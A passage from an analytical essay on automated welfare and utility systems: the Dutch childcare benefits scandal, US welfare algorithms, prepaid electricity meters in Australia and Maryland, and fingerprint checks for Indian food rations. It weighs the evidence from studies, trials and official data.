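The rule set the amount each family owed. The model affected only a family's chance of being checked, and it did not affect even that when the office stopped payments to all parents who used an agency. In the earlier example, a proportionate rule would have cut the loss by 97 per cent with the same model in place. An unbiased model would have spread the checks differently, but each family caught would still have owed €10,000.

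The dates also support this argument. Officials adopted the strict rule in 2009 and were demanding full repayment from parents who used one agency, De Appelbloesem, before the model existed. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) strongly criticises the model, but dates it to 2013 and traces the harsh enforcement to earlier policies. The model still mattered a great deal to the people it selected. Its use of nationality put extra checks on people who were not Dutch citizens, which made the harm discriminatory, but the harm was ruinous because of the strict rule.

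van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, make a similar argument about Rotterdam, which used a model with 315 variables to score welfare recipients for fraud. Struggling mothers from migrant backgrounds were among those with the highest scores. The researchers trace this to decades of Dutch policy that treated single mothers and migrants as suspect, and they think a careful reader of the list of variables could have seen the problem before anyone used the model. A history of similar attitudes doesn't prove that they shaped this model. But the city trained it on past cases, so there was an obvious route by which they could have.

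### What the Dutch operators wanted

Some of the evidence fits the critics' view closely. In late 2013 the social affairs ministry planned to force bad childminding agencies out of business. One of its methods was to deprive the agencies of income by stopping the allowance of parents whose records contained errors, so the parents' loss was part of the plan. The state secretary for finance, Frans Weekers, had also told parliament that stricter checks could affect law-abiding people, though he mentioned only longer waits for payment.

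Other evidence shows officials trying to soften the rule. In 2012 Weekers wanted De Appelbloesem's parents to pay only their missing contributions. He dropped the idea after the Council of State upheld full recovery and his officials advised him there was no legal alternative. Two years later the tax authority proposed the same change for all such parents, but social affairs ministry officials opposed changing the law. One ministry ran the benefit and the other set the policy, and each could leave the matter to the other. In 2017 a senior specialist in the benefits office recommended compensation for one group of parents, but managers did not follow the advice.

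Several ministers testified that they had not known about the methods. They had an interest in saying so, but the inquiry found little sign in the files that officials had warned them clearly. This looks more like indifference than a plan to impoverish families. The weaker version of the critics' claim, that operators *accepted* the harm, has better support, because senior officials knew that their approach would harm innocent parents and kept using it.

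The savings target, which came to at most €175 million over seven years, made that easier. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) puts average compensation at €40,400 per recognised victim, or about €1.8 billion for 44,000 people. The state lost heavily, but the managers who had to meet the target each year did not have to budget for the compensation.

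### How systems drift from help to control

Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, turns the critics' view into a testable claim. He argues that welfare systems both help and control people, and that ordinary budget politics pushes these systems towards control. An agency can announce how much fraud it stopped, but it can't easily count the crises that timely payments prevented. He used 52 documents to compare six American systems at two or three points in time.

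| System | Task | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Detect unemployment benefit fraud | Accused people automatically; courts and legislators later intervened |
| New York | Detect unemployment benefit fraud | Emergency tool became permanent, and appeals became harder |
| Illinois | Assign Medicaid patients to health plans | Grew to cover about 80 per cent of recipients |
| Allegheny County | Score reports of child neglect | Little change in nine years |
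| Washington State | Help young people leaving foster care | Legislature strengthened the help twice |
| Los Angeles County | Find people at risk of homelessness | No drift in four years |

Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The accusations began with one administrative decision, but the litigation and reforms that followed took nine years and ended in a $20 million settlement, or about $500 for each person accused. New York's labour department claimed to have prevented over $36 billion in fraud but could not document the figure when the state's auditor asked.

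Los Angeles also uses a predictive model built on data from several agencies. If the model wrongly picks someone, that person gets help they may not have needed, and the county bears the cost. Dedyaev concludes that whether a system helps or controls people depends on who bears the consequences of its mistakes. The argument is partly circular, because he also defines controlling systems by who bears those consequences. It still has some support, because the other features he tracked, such as the quality of appeals, got worse mainly in systems that already made recipients bear the consequences of mistakes.

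He chose the cases to illustrate parts of his theory and coded them alone, so his count of three drifting systems out of six cannot be used to estimate how common drift is. He also traces both unemployment systems to the pandemic, although Michigan's began in 2013, which weakens his case against blaming crises. The main trial of the Los Angeles programme is unpublished, so the programme's benefits remain uncertain.

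Los Angeles and Washington count against the critics' strongest claim, that such systems exist to punish the poor. Washington's designers wrote down which kind of mistake they preferred to make, and the legislature twice backed them with new laws. A public body short of money can run a predictive system for years without turning it against the people it serves, which fits Alston's view that governments have a choice. Amsterdam also gave up Smart Check when it could not show that the model was fair.

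### When the state set out to help

The Dutch compensation scheme tests the opposite case, an operator that wants to be generous. The government promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each and had assessed over 69,000 applications by the end of 2025. It accepted, among others, parents whose allowance had stopped without a letter giving them the chance to respond, and it took their word that no letter had come.

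Officials had records showing that many of these letters did go out. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), seven people close to the scheme told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not victims. Ministers had blocked the use of the records, partly because they feared seeming to mistrust parents again. The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure but said it could not confirm any figure without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, the wrongful payments totalled at least €600 million.

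Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the government will not reclaim the compensation it wrongly paid to thousands of parents, and that internal documents suggest these extra cases delayed help for real victims. In early 2026 about 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee to assess their further losses. The committee could handle 900 cases a year, so the last parents would have waited about ten years, and the ministry began steering parents towards quicker standard offers.

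The change of purpose made a real difference, since the state, which had presumed parents guilty, now presumed them honest. But despite its good intentions, it again applied an easy rule without using information it already held. Some of the harm again fell on people who had done nothing wrong, including families in the queue.

### Bans and a free minimum

If the operator's purpose causes the harm, critics have reason to prefer remedies that limit what the operator may do. Amnesty International wants governments to ban the use of nationality and ethnicity in scoring people for possible fraud. That ban would have removed one indicator from the Dutch model, but the Rotterdam model could still have used language courses and neighbourhoods, which can stand in for ethnicity. An operator without data on nationality also finds it harder to check whether its model treats migrants worse.

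In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the British campaign group Big Brother Watch demands a halt to any tool with unexplained bias. Its targets include the model that screens about a million requests a year for advances of Universal Credit. A halt protects people while officials look for the cause of the bias. But it also returns decisions to caseworkers, who can be biased too, as Amsterdam found. In the Netherlands, a halt would not have helped much unless officials had also dropped the all-or-nothing rule, which they did in December 2019.

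Bond and Dugard propose giving everyone a free minimum of essential supplies, paid for by charging heavy users more. Because nobody would have to apply, this would avoid the burden that left most of Johannesburg's poor households unregistered for extra free water. Defenders of prepayment object that the proposal spends money on rich households too, and that a utility required to provide free supplies will be less keen to connect poor areas.

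Charging heavy users more partly solves this problem. Suppose water costs 5 rand a kilolitre, everyone gets 6 kilolitres free, and each kilolitre above 15 carries a surcharge of 2 rand. A rich household that uses 30 kilolitres a month saves 30 rand on the free water and pays 30 rand in surcharges, so it gains nothing. But 16 people sharing a plot in Phiri, each using 50 litres a day, need 24 kilolitres a month. They pay a surcharge of 18 rand, which cancels more than half of the 30 rand they save on the free water. To protect them, the city would again need to know how many people live on each plot.

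## Do prepaid meters cause hardship or only reveal it?

Critics and defenders of prepayment agree that poor households often run out of credit. Defenders blame low incomes and high prices. They argue that a family that can't afford its electricity would fall behind on a monthly bill too, and that the meter only makes the shortage visible on the day it happens. Critics reply that the meter makes things worse because a family that runs short of money loses power almost at once, whereas a family with a bill would have weeks to find the money.

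The dispute is about one quantity:

effect of the meter = hardship with a prepaid meter − hardship of the same household with a monthly bill

Nobody can observe the same household with a prepaid meter and with a regular bill at the same time, and comparing prepaid households with billed ones can mislead. For example, prepaid households might go without heating on 30 days a year and billed households on 10. If the prepaid households are poorer and would have gone without on 25 days even with a bill, the meter accounts for only 5 days of the 20-day gap.

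To tell whether prepaid meters cause hardship or only reveal it, researchers would have to assign meters at random to similar households, then record how long each household was without power, what it owed and what else it gave up. The Cape Town study randomised the order in which customers switched to prepaid meters, but it had records only of purchases, not of cut-offs. The most detailed published records of cut-offs come from Australia, and they cover only people who prepay.

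### Heat, cold and cut-offs in the Northern Territory

Longden and colleagues obtained daily smart-meter data for 3,300 prepaid households in 28 remote communities and matched them with temperatures at the nearest weather station. In the 2018–19 financial year, 91 per cent of the households lost power at least once because their credit ran out, and 74 per cent lost it more than ten times. *Temperature extremes exacerbate energy insecurity*, a blog post by one of the researchers, reports 170,226 disconnections, about 52 per household. About 49,000 happened on very hot or very cold days.

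| Average temperature that day | Chance of losing power |
|---|---|
| 20–25 °C | 1 in 17 |
| 34–40 °C | 1 in 11 |
| 0–10 °C | 1 in 6 |

These chances come from a *random-effects probit* model, which has roughly this form:

chance of a cut-off = Φ(temperature + month + level of electricity use + household effect)

The terms in brackets add up to a score, which Φ, the cumulative normal curve, converts into a probability between 0 and 1. The household effect allows some homes to be at greater risk all year for reasons missing from the data, such as income. A minority of homes at very high risk would also explain why 52 cut-offs a year, or one day in seven, is more than the table suggests for a typical household.

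Because temperature changes the score, the same weather hurts some households more than others. A score of −1.56 gives a chance of 1 in 17 and a score of −0.97 gives 1 in 6, so a cold day adds about 0.6. If a household has a 1 in 7 chance in mild weather, a score of −1.07, adding 0.6 raises its chance to about 1 in 3. This is almost exactly what the researchers found for the heaviest users in the Territory's two southern climate zones, whose chance rose from 1 in 7 on mild days to 1 in 3 on the coldest days and 1 in 4 on the hottest.

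This is strong evidence about the timing of cut-offs. A family is no poorer on a hot day than on a mild one, so poverty alone can't explain why cut-offs cluster in bad weather. Heating and cooling use up the credit, and people lose power when they most need it. But a family with a monthly bill would also have used more electricity on those days. The model compares days, and the data include no billed households, so it can't show what would have happened to the same people without the meter.

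### What happens when households get more money

Original Power's *The Right to Power* (2025), a project with Western Sydney University, combined a survey of 308 households with data from four of the five Australian retailers that offer prepayment. The national count of over 440,000 cut-offs in a year comes from this report. Of those cut-offs, 92 per cent lasted less than a day, but 36,212 continued overnight.

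Some of its findings support the defenders' view. Governments put relief payments on every prepaid meter in Western Australia, worth A$500 in 2023 and A$750 in 2024, half in the middle of the year and half at the end. Cut-offs fell significantly for two to five weeks each time. Five weeks after the mid-year payments, cut-offs were still at half their usual number. In the Northern Territory, cut-offs rose once the day's maximum passed 39.5 °C, but in Western Australia the researchers found no notable effect of temperature. They attribute this to the December payments, which arrived just before the hottest weeks.

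So more money prevents cut-offs, as we would expect if poverty causes them. The effect was temporary because the credit ran out. Households in most regions spent an average of about A$2,700 a year on electricity, or A$52 a week, so a payment of A$250 to A$375 would cover five to seven weeks.

Other findings support the critics. Between 36 and 56 per cent of cut-offs in the Northern Territory ended when the household drew on emergency credit. That credit was available before the power went off, so an early warning might have prevented many of these cut-offs. The Territory's retailers provided no warning of low credit, and 49 per cent of the people surveyed across the four regions wanted one. Emergency credit is a loan, though, so a warning would only have delayed the cut-off for some of these households.

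The Northern Territory's regulator has suggested, citing anecdotal evidence, that some cut-offs may have causes other than hardship. *The prepay “poverty premium”* (Riley, Klerck and colleagues, 2025) quotes the remark as an example of how official reports play the problem down. The remark also weakens the view that the meter only reveals poverty. If a family has money but loses power because nobody noticed the balance was low, prepayment caused the cut-off.

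The regulator's own figures allow a rough test. In the Territory's four main towns, the average prepaid meter ran out of credit 42.8 times in 2022–23, for 355 minutes each time:

42.8 × 355 minutes = 15,194 minutes, or about 253 hours

That is ten and a half days a year without power. If the retailer disconnected one in ten similar households on monthly bills, each would have to stay disconnected for 105 days for the group to average as much. Empty houses probably inflate the prepaid figure, since nobody tops up a meter while the family is away. But even half that figure would be high for billed customers, whom retailers are supposed to disconnect only as a last resort. Prepayment therefore very likely increases the time these households spend without power. Whether it makes them worse off overall is less certain, because it also keeps them from building up large debts.

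### The extra price for heavier users

A prepaid household may also pay more for the same electricity. In the Northern Territory, billed customers pay a fixed daily charge and a lower price per unit, while prepaid customers pay no daily charge and a higher price per unit. For a household that uses q kilowatt-hours a day:

extra cost of prepaying = (p − s) × q − f

Here p is the prepaid price (A$0.3090 in 2023), s is the standard price (A$0.2811) and f is the daily charge (A$0.5542). The extra cost of prepaying is zero when daily use, q, equals f ÷ (p − s), or about 19.9 kilowatt-hours. A one-bedroom home that used 11 kilowatt-hours a day saved about A$90 a year by prepaying, and a four-bedroom home that used 30 paid about A$103 more.

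Using the 2018–19 data on remote households, Riley and colleagues estimated the premium at A$57 to A$253 a year for homes with median use of 26 to 48 kilowatt-hours a day. About half of the 3,300 households were in these groups. Many heavy users are large families or families sharing a home in badly insulated public housing, so some of the people most likely to run out of credit pay extra under the tariff.

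The premium is unfair, but it is too small to explain much of the hardship. At the 2019 prepaid price, a home that used 48 kilowatt-hours a day would have spent about A$5,018 a year. The A$253 premium is 5 per cent of that, or roughly 18 days of electricity. The premium also comes from the tariff, so a government could remove it by charging prepaid and billed customers the same prices, without changing the meters.

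### Why Britain's rate is so much lower

British prepayment customers are disconnected far less often than households in the remote Northern Territory communities, where only 9 per cent got through a year without losing power. In an analysis of 2.3 million prepayment meters in Great Britain, about 78 per cent had no disconnection in a year, leaving roughly 500,000 with at least one.

Citizens Advice estimated from a survey that 3.2 million people in Britain ran out of credit on their prepaid meters in 2022 because they could not afford to top up. Energy prices were exceptionally high that year, but in 2026 the charity was still helping more people with self-disconnection than before the energy crisis.

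The gap between the countries has several causes. The median household in the Territory study used 24 kilowatt-hours a day. A typical British home uses about 7, because it rarely has air conditioning and usually burns gas for heat. Australian poverty is also more concentrated. Riley and colleagues estimate that 57 per cent of Indigenous people in very remote areas live on less than half the median income. In very remote parts of the Territory, 55 per cent of Indigenous housing is overcrowded, and a third of the people Original Power surveyed said it was hard to stay connected when visitors came. British prepayment customers are more mixed. Some chose to prepay, but suppliers fitted meters by force in other homes.

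The rules differ too. British suppliers have to offer emergency credit, keep the power on at night and look for customers whose credit is running out. Meters in the Territory typically cut off power only between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. on a weekday, or when the shop is open. This avoids cut-offs in the middle of the night but concentrates them in the hottest part of the day. Of the Territory households surveyed, 95 per cent topped up at a shop, which is slower than using a phone.

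Prepaid meters in both countries cut the supply when the credit runs out, so the meter alone can't produce the Territory's figures. A defender of the meters could attribute the difference to poverty, and a critic to the rules. Britain has both less extreme poverty and stronger rules, so comparing the two countries can't show how much each contributes.

### When a power cut does not count as a disconnection

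In many countries, a utility must usually send notices, offer a payment plan and wait for extreme weather to pass before it disconnects a customer. These rules often exclude prepaid customers because of how they define a disconnection. Riley and colleagues quote a Northern Territory retailer that defines a disconnection as an action to stop the flow of electricity, but adds that the term "does not include an interruption". The retailer defines a self-disconnection as an interruption that occurs because the meter has no credit. Under these definitions, a household that runs out of credit has not been disconnected, so the protections against disconnection do not apply.

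A billed customer in Australia can owe thousands of dollars and stay connected by paying a few dollars a week under an agreed plan. One person Original Power interviewed described the contrast with prepaid meters: "prepayment disconnection is the first thing."

Some retailers attach payments to a meter or a card and hold no customer account, so they can't tell who needs help. One retailer's employee told Original Power that "we don't know who the customer is" and so staff could not flag cases of family violence. In the Northern Territory, only 6 to 15 per cent of prepaid households received the Territory's energy concession, which people must apply for and renew every year. South Australia automatically credits its concession to every prepaid meter in its remote communities.

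Some rules define hardship for prepaid customers, but the share who qualify depends heavily on the definition. The national definition requires three cut-offs of more than four hours each within three months, and 7 to 13 per cent of customers met it, depending on the retailer. Western Australia's code requires only two cut-offs of more than two hours in a month, and 22 to 50 per cent met that. Original Power heard that retailers outside South Australia rarely contacted such customers to offer help.

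*Disconnected during disruption* (Riley, White and colleagues, 2023) describes how emergency protections for billed customers in Australia during the pandemic did not reach Indigenous households that prepaid. According to the blog post on the remote communities, 1,467 of 2,074 prepaid households in the Territory's main towns lost power at least once between April and June 2020. The average was nearly nine cut-offs per household in those three months, each lasting almost five hours. These figures also lack a comparison group of billed households, but a ban on disconnections would by definition have kept most of these homes connected.

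Extending a weather rule to prepaid customers would be fairly cheap. Original Power estimates that keeping the power on in the Territory on days above 40 °C, without adding to anyone's debt, would have cost A$351,516 in 2024. That is about A$45 for each of the 7,794 Territory homes in its data.

### FlexPay in Baltimore

Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE), which has about 1.3 million electricity customers in Maryland, is now asking its regulator for a prepaid scheme, and the dispute over it concerns the same gap. In *BGE Highlights its Proposed BGE FlexPay Program* (2026), a sponsored article in AFRO American Newspapers, the company compares FlexPay to a prepaid phone. The company says customers could start with $40, follow their use almost in real time and receive alerts when their balance is low. They would pay no deposit, late fees or reconnection charges, could pay off old debts while staying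 connected, and could return to monthly bills at any time.

Unpaid bills are a real problem for the utility. News From The States reports that BGE customers' total overdue debt rose from $44.6 million in March 2019 to $224.2 million in March 2026. FlexPay is also voluntary, so customers it harms can leave, unlike prepaid households in Queensland and South Australia, where prepayment is mandatory.

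Opponents of BGE's prepaid FlexPay plan say that customers who join would give up protections against disconnection. *BGE's prepaid FlexPay plan would waive disconnection protections* (Biagio and Kasper, 2026) reports that seven of the eight letters supporting the plan came from organisations with ties to BGE. *Advocates say more customers could lose power under BGE's FlexPay proposal* (Colon, 2026) reported on 12 November that BGE was still seeking approval and that one consumer advocate had called FlexPay a "terrible proposal".

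The Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order No. 88438* (2017) granted such a waiver for an earlier BGE pilot. It exempted BGE from most of the usual rules on termination and let it remotely cut off up to 1,000 volunteers when their balance reached zero. Unlike the Australian retailer, BGE could not rely on a definition and had to ask for an exemption, so the regulator could set conditions. BGE had to give customers five more days on request, contact customers within 72 hours of cutting them off, and exclude people with a medical certificate. The winter rule, which forbids cut-offs when the morning forecast is 32 °F (0 °C) or below, stayed in force.

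Maryland also has a heat rule, which applies when the forecast reaches 95 °F (35 °C). Keeping both rules in FlexPay would deal with much of the danger that the Australian research found, but it would not help a family that runs out of money on a mild day.

The 2017 order also shows that leaving a voluntary scheme can be difficult. BGE had wanted to credit volunteers' security deposits to their prepaid accounts. The regulator refused, partly because anyone who wanted to return to monthly bills would then have had to pay a new deposit. Under the pilot's terms, a quarter of each payment from a customer in arrears went towards the old debt, so a $40 payment bought $30 of electricity. In effect, the household paid a third more for electricity until it had cleared the debt.

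### What the Baltimore pilot found

The pilot is one of the few cases in which anyone has compared the disconnections of prepaid and billed customers. The Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order Suspending Prepaid Pilot Program* (2021) summarises an evaluation that BGE commissioned from a non-profit research institute. The share of participants who faced at least one collections action, such as a warning about an unpaid bill, fell from 70 per cent before they enrolled to 29 per cent afterwards. The average disconnection became shorter, compared both with the year before and with customers outside the pilot. Of those who stayed for a full year, 96 per cent were satisfied.

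Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents consumers, pointed out that before the pandemic BGE had disconnected prepaid customers 8 per cent more often than billed ones. Both sides can be right:

total time without power = number of cut-offs × average length

Even with 8 per cent more cut-offs, the total time without power falls if the average cut-off shortens by more than 7.4 per cent (1 ÷ 1.08 = 0.926). Prepayment may therefore have meant more interruptions but fewer hours without power, which would be the opposite of the likely result in the Northern Territory. One long cut-off is worse than several short ones for someone who has to keep insulin cold, while any cut-off is dangerous for someone on a breathing machine.

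None of these figures is strong evidence. The participants had volunteered, so they may already have differed from billed customers. The satisfaction rate excludes people who quit before the year was up. Collections actions were bound to fall, because customers who pay in advance leave few new bills to collect.

The pandemic reached Maryland about seven months after the pilot began, and in March 2020 the governor banned disconnections, including those of prepaid customers. These customers still received low-balance alerts, but many paid late or stopped paying. This suggests that disconnection, more than the alerts, had made people pay on time, although many households also lost income that spring. The People's Counsel estimated that up to 33 per cent of participants could have faced disconnection without the ban.

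In 2021 BGE told the regulator that the pandemic had skewed the data and asked to run the pilot for another year. The regulator refused and suspended the pilot. In 2026 the company nevertheless described the results as "encouraging" and said that participants had used less energy and developed better payment habits. The reported fall in use needs careful interpretation because disconnection also reduces use. The regulator's staff had insisted in 2017 that any comparison of energy use exclude the time when participants were disconnected.

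### The comparison still missing

The Australian and Maryland data do not show how prepaid meters affect total hardship. A household with a prepaid meter may lose power more often but owe less. Nobody has measured power loss, debt and what people cut back on to stay connected in similar households with and without prepaid meters. The evidence also does not separate the effect of the meter from the effects of the tariff, warnings and legal rules that come with it, although a regulator can change each of these separately.

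FlexPay could provide much of the missing evidence if Maryland approved it as a trial. BGE could randomly assign volunteers to three groups. The first would stay on monthly bills, the second would prepay and lose power when their balance reached zero, and the third would prepay but return to monthly billing at zero, as the People's Counsel proposed in 2021. Comparing the two prepaid groups would show the effect of the cut-off, and comparing the third group with the first would show the effect of paying in advance without it. BGE would have to record the length of every cut-off, the temperature at the time and each household's debts, and ask people whether they had gone without food, medicine or cooling.

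Such a trial would provide little evidence about people who never chose to prepay. Tasmania may provide more, because in 2022 it withdrew the rules that allowed prepayment, and prepaying customers had to move to bills. Their records from before and after could show whether the same households lost power less often once they were billed, and how much debt they took on instead.

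## Does the same identity check harm people in one programme and not in another?

The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran large randomised trials of another automated gate, the fingerprint check, and recorded what people received. Two Indian states introduced the checks in their welfare programmes and let the researchers decide by lottery which areas went first. In Andhra Pradesh, recipients got more money and got it sooner, but in Jharkhand many poor families lost their food rations. If the check were harmful in itself, it should have done damage in both states, so the two trials come close to directly testing whether the harm depends on where and how the check is used.

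Both trials measure *leakage*, the difference between what the government sends out and what entitled people receive. Most of it is theft by the officials or shopkeepers who handle the benefits along the way.

### How the check works at a ration shop

India's Public Distribution System sells grain and a few other goods far below the market price through local ration shops. In Jharkhand the average household's entitlement is worth about 595 rupees a month, or 14 per cent of the poverty line. Any family member used to be able to collect it with a paper card, and in practice a neighbour could too. From August 2016 the state began to require a fingerprint. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, describe the procedure, which can go wrong at almost every step:

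| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The dealer types the ration card number into a machine, which lists the family members who have linked their Aadhaar number (India's national identity number) to the card | Nobody in the family has linked a number, so the list is empty |
| The dealer selects the person who has come to the shop | The linked person is ill or at work |
| That person puts a finger on a scanner, and the machine checks the print against a central database | The print is too worn to match, or there is no network |
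| After three failures, the customer can ask for a one-time password by text message | The family has no phone, or the number on record is out of date |
| The dealer enters the amount sold, and the machine prints a receipt and reads it aloud | The dealer enters more grain than the customer gets, and turns the volume down |

About 15 per cent of shops had machines that worked offline, storing the fingerprint for later instead of checking it on the spot. Either way, the check shows who came to the shop but can't show how much grain they took home.

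### Andhra Pradesh: smartcards and a paper alternative

Andhra Pradesh used fingerprints to identify people when it paid wages and pensions. The wages came from a national scheme that guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid work a year, and the pensions went to poor people who were old, widowed or disabled. Before that, workers collected their wages at a post office, often through a local official who kept their passbooks.

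Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, studied two changes that the state made together. Banks arranged for local women to pay out the cash in the village, and recipients enrolled for a smartcard that stored their fingerprints. The card reader checked one of the recipient's ten fingers, chosen at random, against the print on the card, so it did not need a network. A village switched to the new system once 40 per cent of its recipients had enrolled. The women also paid recipients who had not enrolled, using a paper list and the old proof of identity.

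The trial covered 157 subdistricts and about 19 million people. The lottery assigned 112 subdistricts to an early group and 45 to a group that waited about two years. As in the Cape Town experiment, the researchers compared the early areas with those still waiting. After two years, only about half of payments in the early subdistricts went to people with cards. The results therefore measure the effect of the state's decision to introduce the system, including the delays and failures in introducing it.

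Collecting a wage payment took 22 minutes less than the 112 minutes it took in the late areas. Wages also arrived 6 to 10 days sooner, down from an average wait of 34 days. Weekly earnings from the scheme rose by 24 per cent while the government spent about the same, so the extra money must have come from what officials had been taking. Leakage fell from an estimated 31 per cent to 18 per cent. This is less certain than the rise in earnings because many households held several job cards, which required an adjustment. With the adjustment, a difference this large could arise by chance about one time in nine.

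The share of households that got any work rose by 7 percentage points, from 42 per cent, probably because officials had been claiming wages in the names of real people who had done no work. Once those people had cards, officials could keep claiming only by giving them work. Leakage from pensions roughly halved, from 6 per cent to about 3, and the number of pensioners did not change.

In villages that had switched, people without cards saved as much time as cardholders, about 33 minutes per payment, but leakage fell only among cardholders. This comparison is weaker than the trial itself, since active workers were more likely to enrol, but it makes sense because the local agents made payment quicker for everybody, while the fingerprints stopped theft only where people used them. The paper list also had a drawback, as about 11 per cent of the households on the sampled job cards did not exist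 or had moved away for good, and the new system hardly changed that.

The researchers looked for people who had lost out. The worst-served tenth of recipients in the early areas did no worse than the worst-served tenth in the late areas, and the same was true at every higher point in the ranking. Some people may still have lost out if others gained enough to take their places in the ranking.

### Jharkhand: the fingerprint check on its own

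Jharkhand's lottery covered 132 subdistricts. Dealers in 87 of them got fingerprint machines from August 2016, and dealers in the other 45 got them in April and May 2017. The researchers compared households that had to give a fingerprint from January to March 2017 with similar households that still used paper in those months. They also adjusted for each household's results from before the reform.

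On average, the check changed very little. Households in the late areas received goods worth 463 rupees a month, and the check reduced this by an estimated 1 rupee, with a margin of error of about 24 rupees either way. Leakage was 20 per cent in the late areas and did not fall in the early ones. The cost of collecting rations, in time and fares, rose by 7 rupees from 41, partly because wasted trips to the shop doubled from about one every eight months to one every four.

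A minority of households suffered a serious loss that the average does not show. When the reform began, 23 per cent of households had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card, and these households were poorer and less educated than the rest. The value they received fell by 49 rupees a month, about an eighth, and the share receiving nothing in a given month rose by 10 percentage points. Across all households that share rose by 2.4 points, though this estimate is only marginally significant. A rise of 10 points in 23 per cent of households is 2.3 points overall, so the unlinked households could account for nearly all of the overall increase. Muralidharan and colleagues calculate that the check alone deprived almost 300,000 people of their rations.

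This is distributive harm in the plainest sense, since the families who lost were those least able to get their records in order.

### When the state cut the shops' supplies

The state wanted more from the machines than proof of identity. It had always sent each shop enough grain for every household on its list, whatever the dealer had sold the month before. In July 2017 it began to subtract unsold grain, using the machines' records:

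delivery = what customers are entitled to − stock the shop should still have

Officials called this reconciliation. Suppose the state sends a shop the 1,000 kg of grain its customers need each month, but the shop records sales of only 850 kg. After eight months the records show 1,200 kg in the storeroom, so the state sends nothing the next month. Customers will notice no difference if the dealer kept the grain, but they will get none that month if the dealer has already sold it on the open market.

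The state applied the formula to rice and wheat everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected area to compare with, so the researchers projected the trend from the first half of 2017 and measured how far deliveries and household receipts fell below it. Sugar, salt and kerosene, which the formula did not cover, showed no similar drop, so some other change at the ration shops in July is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

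| Change per ration card | Early areas, first month | Late areas, first month | Early areas, four-month average | Late areas, four-month average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in deliveries | 182 rupees | 92 rupees | 86 rupees | 46 rupees |
| Customers' loss | 62 rupees | 20 rupees | 42 rupees | 16 rupees |
| Customers' share of the cut | 34% | 22% | 49% | 34% |

The rest of each cut counts as a fall in leakage. Dealers and customers complained, and officials granted more and more exceptions. The state suspended the formula after four months and brought it back in August 2018.

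In the first month, the share of people who received nothing rose by 13 percentage points in the early areas and by 4.3 points in the late ones. Scaled up, these increases amount to 1.2 to 1.7 million people, depending on whether districts outside the trial were more like the early or the late areas. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in the published version of the Jharkhand study, also count people who lost rations because of the fingerprint check, which brings the total to 1.5 to 2 million. These people lost access at some point, but some may have missed a single month's grain while others went without for much longer.

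### What the lottery shows about past shortfalls

The early and late areas had the same programme, the same machines and, from July, the same formula. The main difference was in how much grain the state thought dealers were holding. Early dealers had used the machines for longer, so the records showed an average of 7,715 kg in their storerooms, against 3,346 kg for late dealers. Early dealers therefore had to answer for over twice as much missing grain, and their customers lost three times as much as the customers of late dealers. This is the only comparison in the two trials that comes close to randomising part of the deployment context, because a lottery decided which areas were early.

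The researchers used this difference to estimate what would have happened if the state had written off the missing grain and started from zero. A simplified version needs only two points. Between the late and early areas, recorded stock rises by 4,369 kg and customers' first-month loss rises by 42 rupees, or 9.6 rupees per 1,000 kg. Following the line back to zero stock gives:

20 − 3.346 × 9.6 = −12 rupees

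The loss in this rough calculation is negative, so customers would have been slightly better off. The researchers' full model also gives a gain, of 7 rupees, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It predicts that leakage would still have fallen by about three quarters.

The estimate assumes that the effect follows a straight line down to zero, which is reasonable because 15 per cent of shops already had very little recorded stock. It also assumes that having the machines for longer changed the results only through the recorded stock. This second assumption would be wrong if, for example, dealers with more practice had become better at entering false sales. Some dealers did enter false sales, since households reported receiving less grain than the machines had recorded.

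### Cancelled ration cards

Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards, many of them because they weren't linked to an Aadhaar number. Between October 2016 and May 2018 it cancelled 144,161 cards in the study districts, about 6 per cent of the total and three times the share cancelled in the previous two years. It cancelled 36 per cent of unlinked cards, compared with 2 per cent of linked ones.

The Wire reported that 213 of the 3,901 cards in the researchers' sample had been cancelled, and that only 26 of those were fake, although the government had described the cancelled cards as fake. The other 88 per cent belonged to real households. Some of these households may have been ineligible, but most rural households in Jharkhand are eligible. In autumn 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died after her family lost its card. Neighbours and activists said she had starved, and the government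 blamed malaria. The state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the card because it was not linked.

Ration cards were not cancelled at random, so the figures describe what happened but don't measure the effect of the Aadhaar rule against an alternative. By May 2018 over 99 per cent of ration cards had a linked number, but this is doubtful evidence of success because cancelling unlinked cards also raises the percentage.

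### The dispute over "pain without gain"

Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi, who have long studied India's ration system, surveyed 890 households in Jharkhand with a colleague in 2017 and concluded that the fingerprint check brought "pain without gain". When the trial's results came out, the three welcomed the confirmation but accused the trial's researchers of presenting the second stage too favourably. They saw three disasters in a row: the fingerprint check, the cancelled cards and the cut in supplies.

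Drèze and colleagues mainly object that the fall in leakage was a temporary recovery of past leakage. The trial measures leakage as deliveries minus what households receive. Suppose a dealer still has 500 kg from earlier months and hands it out in July, when the state delivers nothing. Measured leakage falls sharply, but the dealer has not become any more honest. They add that the drop had disappeared by the fourth month, and that the formula needs complete sales records, which a simpler technology such as smartcards could also supply.

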